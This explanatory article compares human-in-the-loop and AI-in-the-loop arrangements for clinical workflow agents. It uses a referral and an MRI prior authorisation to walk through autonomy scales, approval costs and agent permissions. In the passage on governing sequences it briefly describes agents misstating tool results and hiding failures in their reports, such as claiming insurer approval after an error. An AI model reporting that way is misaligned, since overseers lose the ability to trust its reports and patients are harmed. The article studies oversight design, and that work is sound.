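# Human-in-the-loop versus AI-in-the-loop: the human's role when AI agents carry out workflow steps

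## What the two terms mean and what changes when AI acts

"Human-in-the-loop" and "AI-in-the-loop" describe ways of dividing work between people and artificial intelligence (AI). The loop is the repeating cycle of taking in information, deciding, acting and seeing what happened. Organisations use the terms to say how much control a person keeps when software takes over part of a job, but writers use both in contradictory ways. For years the AI in hospitals and offices mostly gave advice at fixed points, such as a risk score or a suggested reply, and a person did the work. AI agents now do some of the work themselves. An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a records system or an email account. It plans, acts, checks the result and continues until it has finished the task or needs a person.

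### One referral, three arrangements

A family doctor's referral of a patient to a specialist can illustrate the difference. *Closing the Loop* (2017), a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a referral as a series of steps from the doctor's order to the specialist's evaluation and back to the doctor and the patient. Each is a workflow step, meaning one unit of work in a longer process. Along the way, staff have to deal with separate systems for scheduling, billing and insurance authorisation. The process often breaks down. The guide cites a 2010 study in which only half of specialist referrals were completed, and one from 2000 in which almost 70% of specialists had received no information from the referring practice before they saw the patient.

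Suppose a doctor wants a patient with a new heart murmur to see a cardiologist. The clinic could use advisory AI, which informs or recommends while a person carries out each step. Or it could use an executing agent, which carries out the steps itself, with or without a person's approval beforehand.

| | Advisory AI | Executing agent that needs approval | Executing agent that a person monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
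| Who starts | The doctor orders the referral; staff begin each later step | The doctor orders the referral; the agent begins each later step | The doctor orders the referral; the agent begins each later step |
| Who executes | Staff collect records, send the letter and book, with an AI summary and draft to hand | The agent collects records, fills in the insurer's form and prepares the letter; it sends and books once a person agrees | The agent does all of this, including sending and booking |
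| Who authorises | The person who sends the referral, by sending it | A doctor or clerk, for this referral, before it leaves the clinic | Nobody for this referral; the clinic gave a standing permission earlier |
| Who corrects | The same person, in the course of the work | The approver, by editing or refusing | Whoever watches the log or receives an alert, usually after the fact |

Suppose the software picks last year's heart scan instead of last week's. A clerk who attaches the file by hand has it open and may notice the date. An approver sees a finished packet and will catch the mistake only if the approval screen shows the date or the approver opens the attachment. Under monitoring, the cardiologist's office may already have the old scan and may have put the patient on the routine list because of it. The clinic can still send the right scan, but only after someone discovers the mistake.

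### The agent's cycle

Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a short primer for clinicians, distinguishes an agent's model from its harness, two parts that people conflate in everyday talk. The model is the neural network that generates the reasoning. The harness is the software around it that manages permissions, memory and logs, and connects the model to outside tools. The model can act only through the harness, which turns generated text such as "find the patient's heart scans" into a real query and returns the answer for the model to use in its next round of reasoning.

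That round trip is the agent's cycle, which Anthony Chang of CHOC Children's, a Californian children's hospital, describes in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* as "think, plan, act, observe (outcome), reflect, adjust, repeat." In the referral, the agent might plan to collect the records, check the insurance and book. It queries the record, gets two scans and picks one. It then checks the insurer's website and finds that the insurer must approve the visit in advance. The plan didn't cover this, so the agent adds a step, fills in the form and waits for the reply before it looks for an appointment. Older automation cannot do this. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* explains that rule-based software applies fixed logic to structured inputs, whereas an agent can work from free text and handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

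The difference between advising and executing can be small. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Becker's that agents "take some action", such as making a call, preparing an order or creating a summary to review. Only the call takes effect at once, while the order and the summary wait for a person. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations that people built on the n8n platform, makes the same point with email. The same model may write the same reply in both cases, but a person keeps control if the reply is saved as a draft and hands over the action if the system sends it.

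Some health systems already let AI agents complete workflow steps on their own. According to Becker's Hospital Review, MUSC Health in South Carolina uses agents to complete 40% of its prior authorisations (an insurer's advance agreement to cover care) without human involvement, and work that often took staff 30 minutes now takes about one minute.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers who build control systems classify these arrangements by the person's role. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes three. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions.

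Which arrangement fits depends largely on how much time there is to decide. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to understand the situation and weigh the proposal. Monitoring suits work that moves faster than people can decide. The third arrangement suits places where regular contact with an operator is impossible. A referral agent doesn't fit neatly into any one of these, because it runs queries far too quickly for anyone to approve each one, but sending the referral can easily wait an hour for a doctor.

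Recent writing on agents therefore loosens the first definition. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a human in the loop approves every consequential action, and the agent does the rest without approval. A consequential action is one that is hard to reverse or could cause serious harm, cost or loss of rights. The paper examined a public collection of agent loops and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in production. These were coding agents, so the share in clinics or offices could be quite different.

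Even the strict definition covers two arrangements that feel very different to the people in them. Staff at the advisory clinic are in the loop because nothing leaves the clinic without a person's involvement. The doctor who approves a referral completed by an agent is also in the loop, despite doing none of the work to prepare it.

### Automate or collaborate

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, is the fullest attempt to distinguish the two terms. Natarajan and colleagues object that researchers call almost any system with a person in it human-in-the-loop, even though in many of those systems the person is in charge and the AI only helps. They propose calling these systems AI-in-the-loop.

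Two examples show who makes the decision. In the first, an AI system recommends videos. A person can intervene as an ally, by correcting inappropriate recommendations, or as an adversary, by feeding in bad ones. The system takes this input into account, but the AI still decides what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may answer that the patient is in acute pain and relief matters more, or may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. Either way, the physician decides. Without the AI, the consultation would still take place, but it would be a little less efficient or less safe. Natarajan and colleagues regard this as the critical difference.

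They derive three contrasts from it, the first of which is control. A human-in-the-loop system is generally an autonomous agent that may ask people for specific help, while an AI-in-the-loop system intervenes in a decision people were already making.

The paper is less consistent about the source of bias. Its closing discussion traces bias in human-in-the-loop systems mainly to historical data and the knowledge that went into the model, and adds a further risk for AI-in-the-loop systems, that people misread what the AI shows them. An earlier passage puts more weight on the human expert's biases in human-in-the-loop systems and the model's biases in AI-in-the-loop systems. The two accounts fit together if we consider which way information flows. The designer has to worry about whether people are credible when they feed information to the AI, and about whether they can understand the AI when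 it informs them.

The last contrast is evaluation. Developers usually score human-in-the-loop systems on the AI's own performance: accuracy, precision (how many of the flagged cases are real) and recall (how many of the real cases it flags). For AI-in-the-loop systems, Natarajan and colleagues want to measure effects on people, such as health outcomes and fairness. They also call it essential to remove each component to test what it contributes. For example, the steroid warning could be right about every diabetic patient and still change no prescriptions, because physicians click past it.

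This last division is hard to accept for agents that carry out workflow steps. When a clinic relies on a doctor to stop an agent's bad referrals, the doctor's vigilance affects patients as much as the agent's accuracy does. The paper's scheme would classify that clinic as human-in-the-loop and focus mostly on the agent.

The authors sort twelve tasks from six fields:

| Field | Automate (human-in-the-loop) | Collaborate (AI-in-the-loop) |
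|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Forming a treatment plan |
| Cars | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs | Managing inventory |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known defects | Quality assurance and compliance |
| Finance | Detecting fraud | Investment advice |
| Education | Grading assignments | Updating the curriculum |

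Some of these placements are debatable. In the fraud entry, the AI flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, but many banks would describe the AI's role as advisory. In the Alzheimer's entry, the AI detects anomalies in scans and other patient data, but it is unclear who tells the patient what.

The paper's answer to such doubts is that the two kinds are usually nested. Automation works best in well-defined contexts, and people matter most where the context is undefined or undefinable. A field usually contains both narrow tasks to automate and a broader judgement for AI to support. Checking for drug interactions, for example, is well understood, but it is part of general diagnosis, which is not. Scanning code for vulnerabilities is similarly part of software engineering. In the referral, checking the patient's insurance is part of deciding whether a murmur needs a cardiologist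 at all. This seems to be the most useful idea in the paper, because it lets a clinic choose between the two kinds at each workflow step instead of for the whole referral process.

### Why the labels clash

Others use the terms as Natarajan and colleagues do, and some did so earlier. *AI in the Loop* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), complained that "human in the loop" suggests a system that hardly needs people, and recommended "AI in the loop" when humans stay in charge. The consultant Dan Taylor-Watt, in *AI in the loop*, applies the phrase to writing: a person drafts, an AI model criticises the draft, and the person decides what to keep. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) adopts it for a planning office, where decisions have legal consequences and the human expert remains the primary actor.

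In this vocabulary, introducing agents moves a workflow *towards* human-in-the-loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) uses the heading "From AI-in-the-loop to human-in-the-loop" and describes agents that make most routine decisions and bring in people for exceptions, high-risk cases and questions of judgement. Staff at a hospital that moved to human-in-the-loop in this sense would give up some control, although anyone who heard about the move would probably guess that they were gaining it.

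*AI-in-the-Loop* (Schöning and Westerkamp, 2023) uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" in the opposite way. In its version, which concerns AI inside devices and controllers, the AI takes the user's place in the main loop, does most of the work, and asks the user when it is unsure or detects a safety-critical situation. This is very close to what the city planning paper calls human-in-the-loop.

"Human-in-the-loop" is also ambiguous on its own. If an agent sends 95 out of 100 referrals unaided and asks a clerk about the other five, the clerk is in the loop in the planning paper's sense. By Hobbs and Li's definition, the clerk is at most on the loop, since 95 referrals went ahead without approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the ambiguity to three traditions that the phrase merges. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended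 harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human provides responses that become training data. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found the term just as unsettled in industry, where it was still "up for grabs" who the humans are and what the loop is.

The terms "advisory AI" and "executing agent" avoid the dispute because they depend only on who carries out the step, which an outsider can check. Whether a person must approve the step first is a separate question that has to be answered for each step.

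### From judging an output to governing a sequence

With advisory AI, a person judges one output at a time, such as a risk score or a draft letter, and accepts it, changes it or ignores it. Kantor argues that agents end this relationship. A chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, while an agent's result may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of runs whose content the user often never sees. The person then has to govern a workflow, sometimes after the final product already exists. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, a paper on nurses as reviewers of AI in primary care, makes a similar point about safety, which now requires the whole sequence of actions to suit the patient's situation and leave an auditable trail, in addition to the accuracy of single outputs.

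When an agent carries out a sequence of steps, an error in one can affect those that follow. An agent that misreads a record can go on to write a letter, fill in a form and book an appointment based on the misreading, and each later document will look consistent with the others. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the whole chain comes out right about 82% of the time. Real chains can do better. Kantor notes that some tools partially check the model because they give fixed, checkable results, as when an insurer's website rejects an invalid membership number. The primer is an argument without measurements, though, and its description of chatbot errors as single and detectable is probably too favorable to chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long generated text was already hard to check, since it often has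 no one correct answer to compare with.

They also explain why reading the agent's own report is a poor substitute for seeing what it did. Agents sometimes call a real tool with the wrong parameters, invent a tool, or misstate what a tool returned, and their reports can hide failures. An agent might write in a referral summary that the insurer has agreed when the website returned an error, and a doctor who reads only the summary has no way to tell. The doctor is also both the user who wants the referral done and the overseer who is supposed to doubt the agent's report.

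Cheng and Cheng describe the change as a shift in risk, from people misinterpreting or over-relying on what advisory AI tells them to agents taking wrong actions. The second risk surely adds to the first rather than replacing it, because people who approve an agent's actions can also trust it too easily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Four tasks remain for people. They direct the agent by choosing its goal and setting its limits. They approve consequential actions before they take effect. They supervise the work that goes ahead without approval, either while it runs or afterwards. They also handle exceptions, which are cases the agent has to hand over because it can't or isn't allowed to finish them. A single referral can require all four tasks, and the same doctor may have to do them between two patients.

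## Deciding which steps an agent may carry out

Before an agent does any of a clinic's work, someone has to decide which steps it may carry out and which of those need a person's approval. A request for prior authorisation is a useful example because it involves both clerical work and medical judgement and ends with a message to another organisation. Suppose the cardiologist who examined the patient with the murmur orders a heart MRI, which the patient's insurer will pay for only if it approves the scan in advance.

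### Listing and grading the steps

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out a procedure in which a hospital divides a workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the result and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. The hospital then looks for reasons to be stricter, such as harm that would be hard to reverse. Finally, it decides who may act on the AI's output, who must sign it off and when a second person must check it.

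For the MRI, the list starts with checking whether the insurer requires authorisation. Staff gather the records, compare them with the insurer's criteria, fill in the form and write a letter explaining why the patient needs the scan. They then submit the request, follow its progress and answer the insurer's questions. If the insurer refuses, someone decides whether to appeal, and staff may have to write and send the appeal. The refusal belongs on the list, though most people would leave it out, because an agent still pursuing its goal may respond to a refusal in a way nobody planned.

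The clinic next separates steps where the agent only reads from steps where it writes or sends. Hospitals have controlled who may see which records for decades. Hughes (2026), who works on AI products, argues in *Healthcare AI Governance* that such controls cannot capture an agent's risk, which depends on what the agent could break. Hughes would look at whether anyone can reverse the action, whether it touched a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person saw them.

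Gathering the patient's scans is a reading step. Saving a draft letter is a writing step, which staff can usually undo by deleting the draft. Submitting the prior authorisation request is a sending step, and once the insurer has the request, the clinic can only correct or withdraw it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) lists submitting such a request, messaging a patient and updating a medication list among the actions that take an AI system from suggesting to executing. Reading also carries some risk, because an agent can open records it doesn't need or misread a date, and that error can end up in every later document.

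Each step then needs to be graded on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon it would show. The last is easy to forget. The insurer's website may reject a request within seconds if the agent leaves out a required attachment, but a letter that understates the patient's breathlessness will look normal until the insurer refuses the request.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, treat reversibility and early detection as parts of recoverability. People can recover from a failure if they can detect it, interrupt the action, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and if the consequences stay within bounds. The paper is about machines that touch patients, but its main rule carries over well to office work: an AI system must be competent, but its authority should also be limited by how well people could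 recover from a plausible failure. A good record on routine requests would therefore not be enough to justify letting an agent abandon an appeal.

People can disagree about the grades. In a help page, the software vendor Magical gives prior authorisation submissions as an example of work where speed matters but "mistakes are recoverable". Its test is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. For a routine MRI it probably would be. But the test works only if somebody does catch the mistake within a day, and a clinic may first learn about a weak letter from the refusal, after the patient has lost days or weeks.

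The clinic can then turn its grades into permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a method based on reversibility and impact, in which the software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The clinic might forbid the agent to change a diagnosis code, let it check the status of a request at any time, and leave submissions to a person. Unclassified actions also go to a person, which is a sensible default. It is hard to decide how finely to sort actions, because coarse categories block safe ones and very fine categories are a burden to maintain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes sending a person any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. Every submission would then go to a person just because it leaves the clinic.

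Grading a whole agent at once works less well. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what it is authorized to do (from read-only access to full transactions), how reversible its actions are, and how many people an error could affect (its "blast radius"). A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. But access to regulated data also scores 3, so any agent that opens patient records would be in the top tier, whether it only looks up the date of a scan or sends appeals on its own.

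### Three scales and what they sort by

Engineers have ranked automation since the 1970s, when Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. A single number can mislead, though, because a system may gather all the information and leave the decision entirely to people.

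*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different level. For the MRI, a clinic could automate almost all of the record gathering and much of the comparison with the insurer's criteria. It could let the cardiologist decide whether to request the scan, and have the agent submit the request after approval (level 5).

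Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They want designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on people, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. Most grading schemes for agents reverse this order, so they may not account for some effects on people. For example, a clerk who no longer gathers the records will know less about the patient when the approval request appears.

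Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort by the role of the user. In the clinic their five roles would look like this:

| Role | What the clerk does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Prepares the request and asks the agent for help with parts of it |
| Collaborator | Shares a plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any part |
| Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and asks for changes while the agent does the work |
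| Approver | Hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off for a consequential action |
| Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. In their ranking, an approver has less contact with the work than a collaborator or a consultant, even though approval sounds like firm control. They ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and point out that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

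The scale has no level for a person who watches an agent and can redirect it but doesn't approve its steps in advance. Many clinics would want this arrangement for routine requests. The scale's observer can only switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running the agent on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This partly conflicts with their main claim, because it measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. A clinic could still use the result to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes.

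The newest of the three scales classifies systems by their authority to execute actions. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels. At A0 the system provides information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it executes an action after a person confirms it. At A3 it acts within set bounds without asking about each case, and at A4 it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

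Two boundaries on this scale matter most. Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1 the agent might tell the cardiologist that the patient meets the insurer's criteria, but a clerk would still have to write the request. At A2 the agent prepares an action that a computer system can execute, such as a completed request with a "submit" button. A person decides in both cases, but acting on advice takes work, during which people may notice a problem, whereas releasing a prepared action takes one click. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case before the system releases the action.

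The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the agent acts under a standing permission from the clinic, without someone clicking to authorise each case.

Liu and Liu grade each task and action together, within the workflow where the system operates, rather than the product as a whole. The same agent might be at A0 when it looks up the status of a request, at A2 when it submits one and at A3 when it sends an appointment reminder. A single grade for the product would be too strict for the lookup or too loose for the submission. It could also go out of date without any change to the product, for instance if a manager switches on automatic sending. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also notes that a highly capable system can have little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its actions. Lawmakers are beginning to make similar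 distinctions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that classifies clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides.

Nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would grade the same step alike, and Liu and Liu say that agreement between graders still needs independent testing. The numbers also mean different things in different schemes. Pan and colleagues reserve tier 0 for decisions that only a physician may make, such as chemotherapy dosing, while A0 is the level of least concern on Liu and Liu's scale.

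### Grading the MRI request

The table applies the A0 to A4 scale to an imaginary clinic's request. Liu and Liu wrote the scale for clinical decision support, so using it for clerical steps goes slightly beyond its original purpose.

| Step | What the agent does | If it goes wrong | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the insurer requires authorisation | Reads the insurer's rules | The scan goes ahead without cover, and the error shows only with the bill | A0, because it only reads; a clerk confirms every "not required" |
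| Gather the records | Reads the chart and assembles a packet | An old scan goes in; the error shows if someone looks at the dates | A0, because staff can repeat it in minutes |
| Compare the records with the criteria | Lists which criteria the patient meets | The agent overstates or overlooks a symptom; the error may show only in a refusal | A1, because a person uses the result to decide whether to go ahead |
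| Fill in the form and draft the letter | Writes inside the clinic's system | The letter makes a claim that the chart doesn't support | A2, because the request is ready to execute but has no effect until someone releases it |
| Submit the request | Sends it to the insurer | A delay, a refusal or a false statement in the clinic's name | A2, because the clinic loses control of it; a clerk approves, and the cardiologist checks the clinical claims |
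| Follow its progress | Reads the insurer's website | The clinic hears about a question late | A0, because the next check corrects the error |
| Answer the insurer's questions | Sends more documents | Private information reaches the insurer without need, and the clinic can't recall it | A3 for documents that a person already cleared for this request; A2 for anything else |
| Decide whether to appeal | Summarises the refusal and the options | The patient goes without a scan they need, and the error may never show | A1, because the choice depends on the patient's condition and wishes |
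| Send the appeal | Drafts it, then sends it | The clinic wastes a chance that it may not get again | A2, because the argument is medical; the cardiologist approves |

Later steps don't always get higher grades than earlier ones. A wrong "not required" when checking the insurer's rules ends the process and leaves nobody with a reason to look again, even though the check looks like the most harmless step. Deciding against an appeal carries a similar risk. Nothing is sent, so software that only checks outgoing messages would let the agent drop the case by doing nothing.

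The clinic puts its main check at submission instead of requiring approval for every draft and lookup. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing checks this way, before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, rather than holding a nominal review at the end.

Another clinic could reasonably choose A3 for some submissions, as MUSC Health has done. The case for A3 is strongest where the criteria are clear, the records are complete and a few days' delay wouldn't harm the patient. It also depends on how many bad requests an approver would otherwise stop.

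### When approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss the clinic avoids by stopping a wrong action, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches (the detection rate), and *c* the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay.

Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the clinic pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is therefore the cheaper option when

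*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

***p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.**

Suppose the agent gets 2% of submissions wrong, each wrong one costs $500 in rework and delay, and a review costs $2. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each review is worth an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6, three times its cost. If the reviewer catches only 10%, each review is worth $1, and the clinic loses an average of $1 per request. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 20% of the errors. To decide whether review is worthwhile, the clinic therefore has to measure how many errors its staff catch as well as how many the agent makes.

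*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A single confidence threshold for all fields is not generally the best choice, because the losses, the costs and the reviewers' effectiveness differ from field to field. The same holds for workflow steps. If the agent picks the wrong record 5% of the time and correcting the mistake costs $10, a separate review of that step is worth at most 50 cents. If 2% of decisions not to appeal are wrong and each wrong decision costs the patient $5,000, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten prevents an average loss of $10 per decision.

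Comparing a person and a machine in this way predates AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* calculates which of them should detect failures, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the harms and benefits of each outcome, and how often failures occur.

The reviewer's effort complicates the rule, because a more careful review catches more errors but costs more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. In the clinic's case, catching every error is worth $10 per request. If each lookup cost $1, a single lookup would be the best choice, with a net gain of $2.20, compared with $1.80 for three and $1 for nine. If each cost 25 cents, nine lookups would be best, with a net gain of $7.75. The share of errors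 caught may change very differently with effort for human reviewers, but the clinic must still choose how thoroughly to check.

Weak reviewers make human review less worthwhile under a cost rule, but some organisations start from a required level of reliability instead, and for them weak reviewers can make more review necessary. In *READY or Not*, a 2026 analysis of deploying agents in businesses, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies met their target only by sending every case to a person.

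### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject good work. If the clerk wrongly holds back 1% of correct requests and each mistake costs $100, this adds about $1 to the cost of every review. At a 60% detection rate, the net benefit falls from $4 to about $3, which doesn't change the decision. The decision could change if the reviewer wrongly held back more requests or the scan were more urgent.

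An average loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An average of $500 per error could mean that every error costs $500, or that one error in a thousand costs $500,000 and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats these cases as equal. But a small clinic has good reason to require approval, even where the calculation is against it, if it couldn't survive the larger loss or if that loss stands for a patient's death, which it doesn't regard as a sum of money.

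Fairness raises two problems. The clinic pays for review, but the patient bears much of the harm from a mistake, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will review too little. The average error rate can also hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose the agent is wrong for 1% of most patients but for 11% of the tenth whose records are partly in another language. The overall error rate is still 2%, and with a 10% detection rate, review is not worthwhile under the rule. For the smaller group alone, a review is worth $5.50, well above its cost. Physicians are unlikely to notice such a pattern case by case. Pan and colleagues want hospitals to look for it in their audits and require stricter review where they find it.

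The rule also treats each action as independent, although one unreviewed error can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this by letting the harm per action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its example of a low-stakes agent, the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, so under the simple rule people would review nothing. When errors can spread, the total cost is lowest if people review about a fifth of the actions. The exact share depends on assumed numbers, and the model optimistically counts every reviewed action as harmless. Still, it shows why a clinic might check some record-gathering even though no single lookup justifies the expense.

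### The AI resident

One way to use these grades is to limit an agent's job description to the low ones. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an "AI resident", named after the hospital residents who train as specialists under senior doctors. The proposal responds to the attention clinicians lose to fragmented computer systems and repetitive digital work. The AI resident prepares packages of low-risk, protocol-based work, with each item linked to its source, and a clinician reviews them.

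For the MRI, the package would contain the form, the letter and the supporting records. A sentence such as "the patient becomes breathless on one flight of stairs" would link to the note where the cardiologist wrote it, so checking it takes seconds. In the approval rule, the links lower *c* and should raise *d*. The proposal also adds deliberate friction where the risk is high. Here, the cardiologist might have to confirm the main clinical claim before the button to submit an appeal works.

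The proposal is less clear about who releases the work. It describes packages for a clinician's review, which suggests A2, but also calls the supervision human-on-the-loop, which suggests A3. A hospital would have to decide which level applies to each kind of package. The proposal is an opinion article without a trial, so the time this approach might save is unknown.

The comparison with a resident is apt in that supervising an agent would be a familiar job for senior physicians. Grover, in *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*, points out that senior physicians in teaching hospitals have long supervised more than they executed, while students, interns and residents did most of the work. But Grover learned medicine by fumbling through that work as an intern, and the senior doctor's task was to make sure this happened. When an agent prepares the package, the hospital gets the paperwork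 done without training a future supervisor.

### The case for stopping at advice or confirmed execution

Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional for hospitals and expect levels A1 or A2 to remain appropriate for some tasks. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* describes a similarly conservative model. Nurses check the large volume of AI output first, but only clinicians with the necessary authority make medication changes, diagnoses and executable orders.

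The limited evidence is a good reason for caution. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, reviewed the research and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. A hospital that wants to move a step to A3 therefore often has no published error rate to use in the approval rule. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association's framework for AI agents similarly requires evidence before an agent is given clinical authority.

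That argument weakens as evidence accumulates, but the argument from accountability doesn't. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want clinicians to stay accountable for treatment decisions, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. On this view, the cardiologist should decide about the appeal even if an agent would choose correctly more often. There is much less reason, on the same view, to involve a person in checking the status of a request.

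Stopping an agent early has drawbacks. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) warn in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* that tools can add to clinicians' workload if people still have to interpret the output, work out the next step and carry it out by hand. Feng and colleagues write that people can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to understand.

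The safety of confirmed execution also depends on how well approvers check the requests. At A1, staff have to engage with the case because they do the work. At A3, the clinic knows that nobody checked the request beforehand and can plan its monitoring accordingly. A clinic at A2 whose approvers catch one bad submission in ten has neither advantage, and under the assumed figures it spends $2 per request for $1 of protection. It should make the requests easier to check or choose a different level for that step.

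## Giving the agent its goal, limits and permissions

Once a clinic has decided which steps an agent may carry out, someone has to write the agent's directions. An experienced clerk needs few directions because they already know when the office considers a job finished, which files are private and whom to ask. An agent has only its training, its directions and whatever it can find in the systems it can open.

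### What to write down

The directions should cover the goal, what counts as done, which data and tools the agent may use, what it must never do, when it must stop and ask, and who receives its questions. For the heart MRI, the goal is to request the insurer's authorisation. It is better to count the task as done when the cardiologist has the insurer's answer. If the task ends when the agent submits the request, nobody is following it when the insurer asks for another document.

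OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, requires a similar agreement before an agent works on its own. This "scope of autonomy" covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (such as money spent or data opened) and the points where the agent must pause. OpenAI recommends recording the allowed tools, deadline and maximum cost in separate fields, so that software can check the agent's actions against them. Every scope also needs a timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, so a forgotten agent does not keep working indefinitely.

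The scope doesn't specify who receives the questions, probably because a chatbot usually has one user. In a clinic, one person may start the agent, another may know the patient and a third may understand the insurer's contract. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, ask who is responsible for the refusal that arrives a week after an agent submits an unreviewed request, and whether the care team hears about it in time to act. They also want organisations to attach preconditions and escalation triggers to each action. For example, the agent might need a recent note from the cardiologist before submitting the MRI request, and it might send any question from the insurer about the diagnosis straight to the cardiologist.

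### Where each limit belongs

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Kantor's definition of the harness includes the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under.

The model supplies general judgement, including about when to ask. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. A clinic can choose a model partly for this tendency, but the model's training would be a poor place for a rule about hotel prices, because the rule may change next year.

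Rules for a particular task belong in the harness. Anthropic gives the examples of flagging any expense over $100 and never submitting expenses without the user's confirmation.

The tools an agent is given should limit what it can do. Without a tool for the expense system, Claude can read a receipt but can't file it. Users of Anthropic's apps can also set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends.

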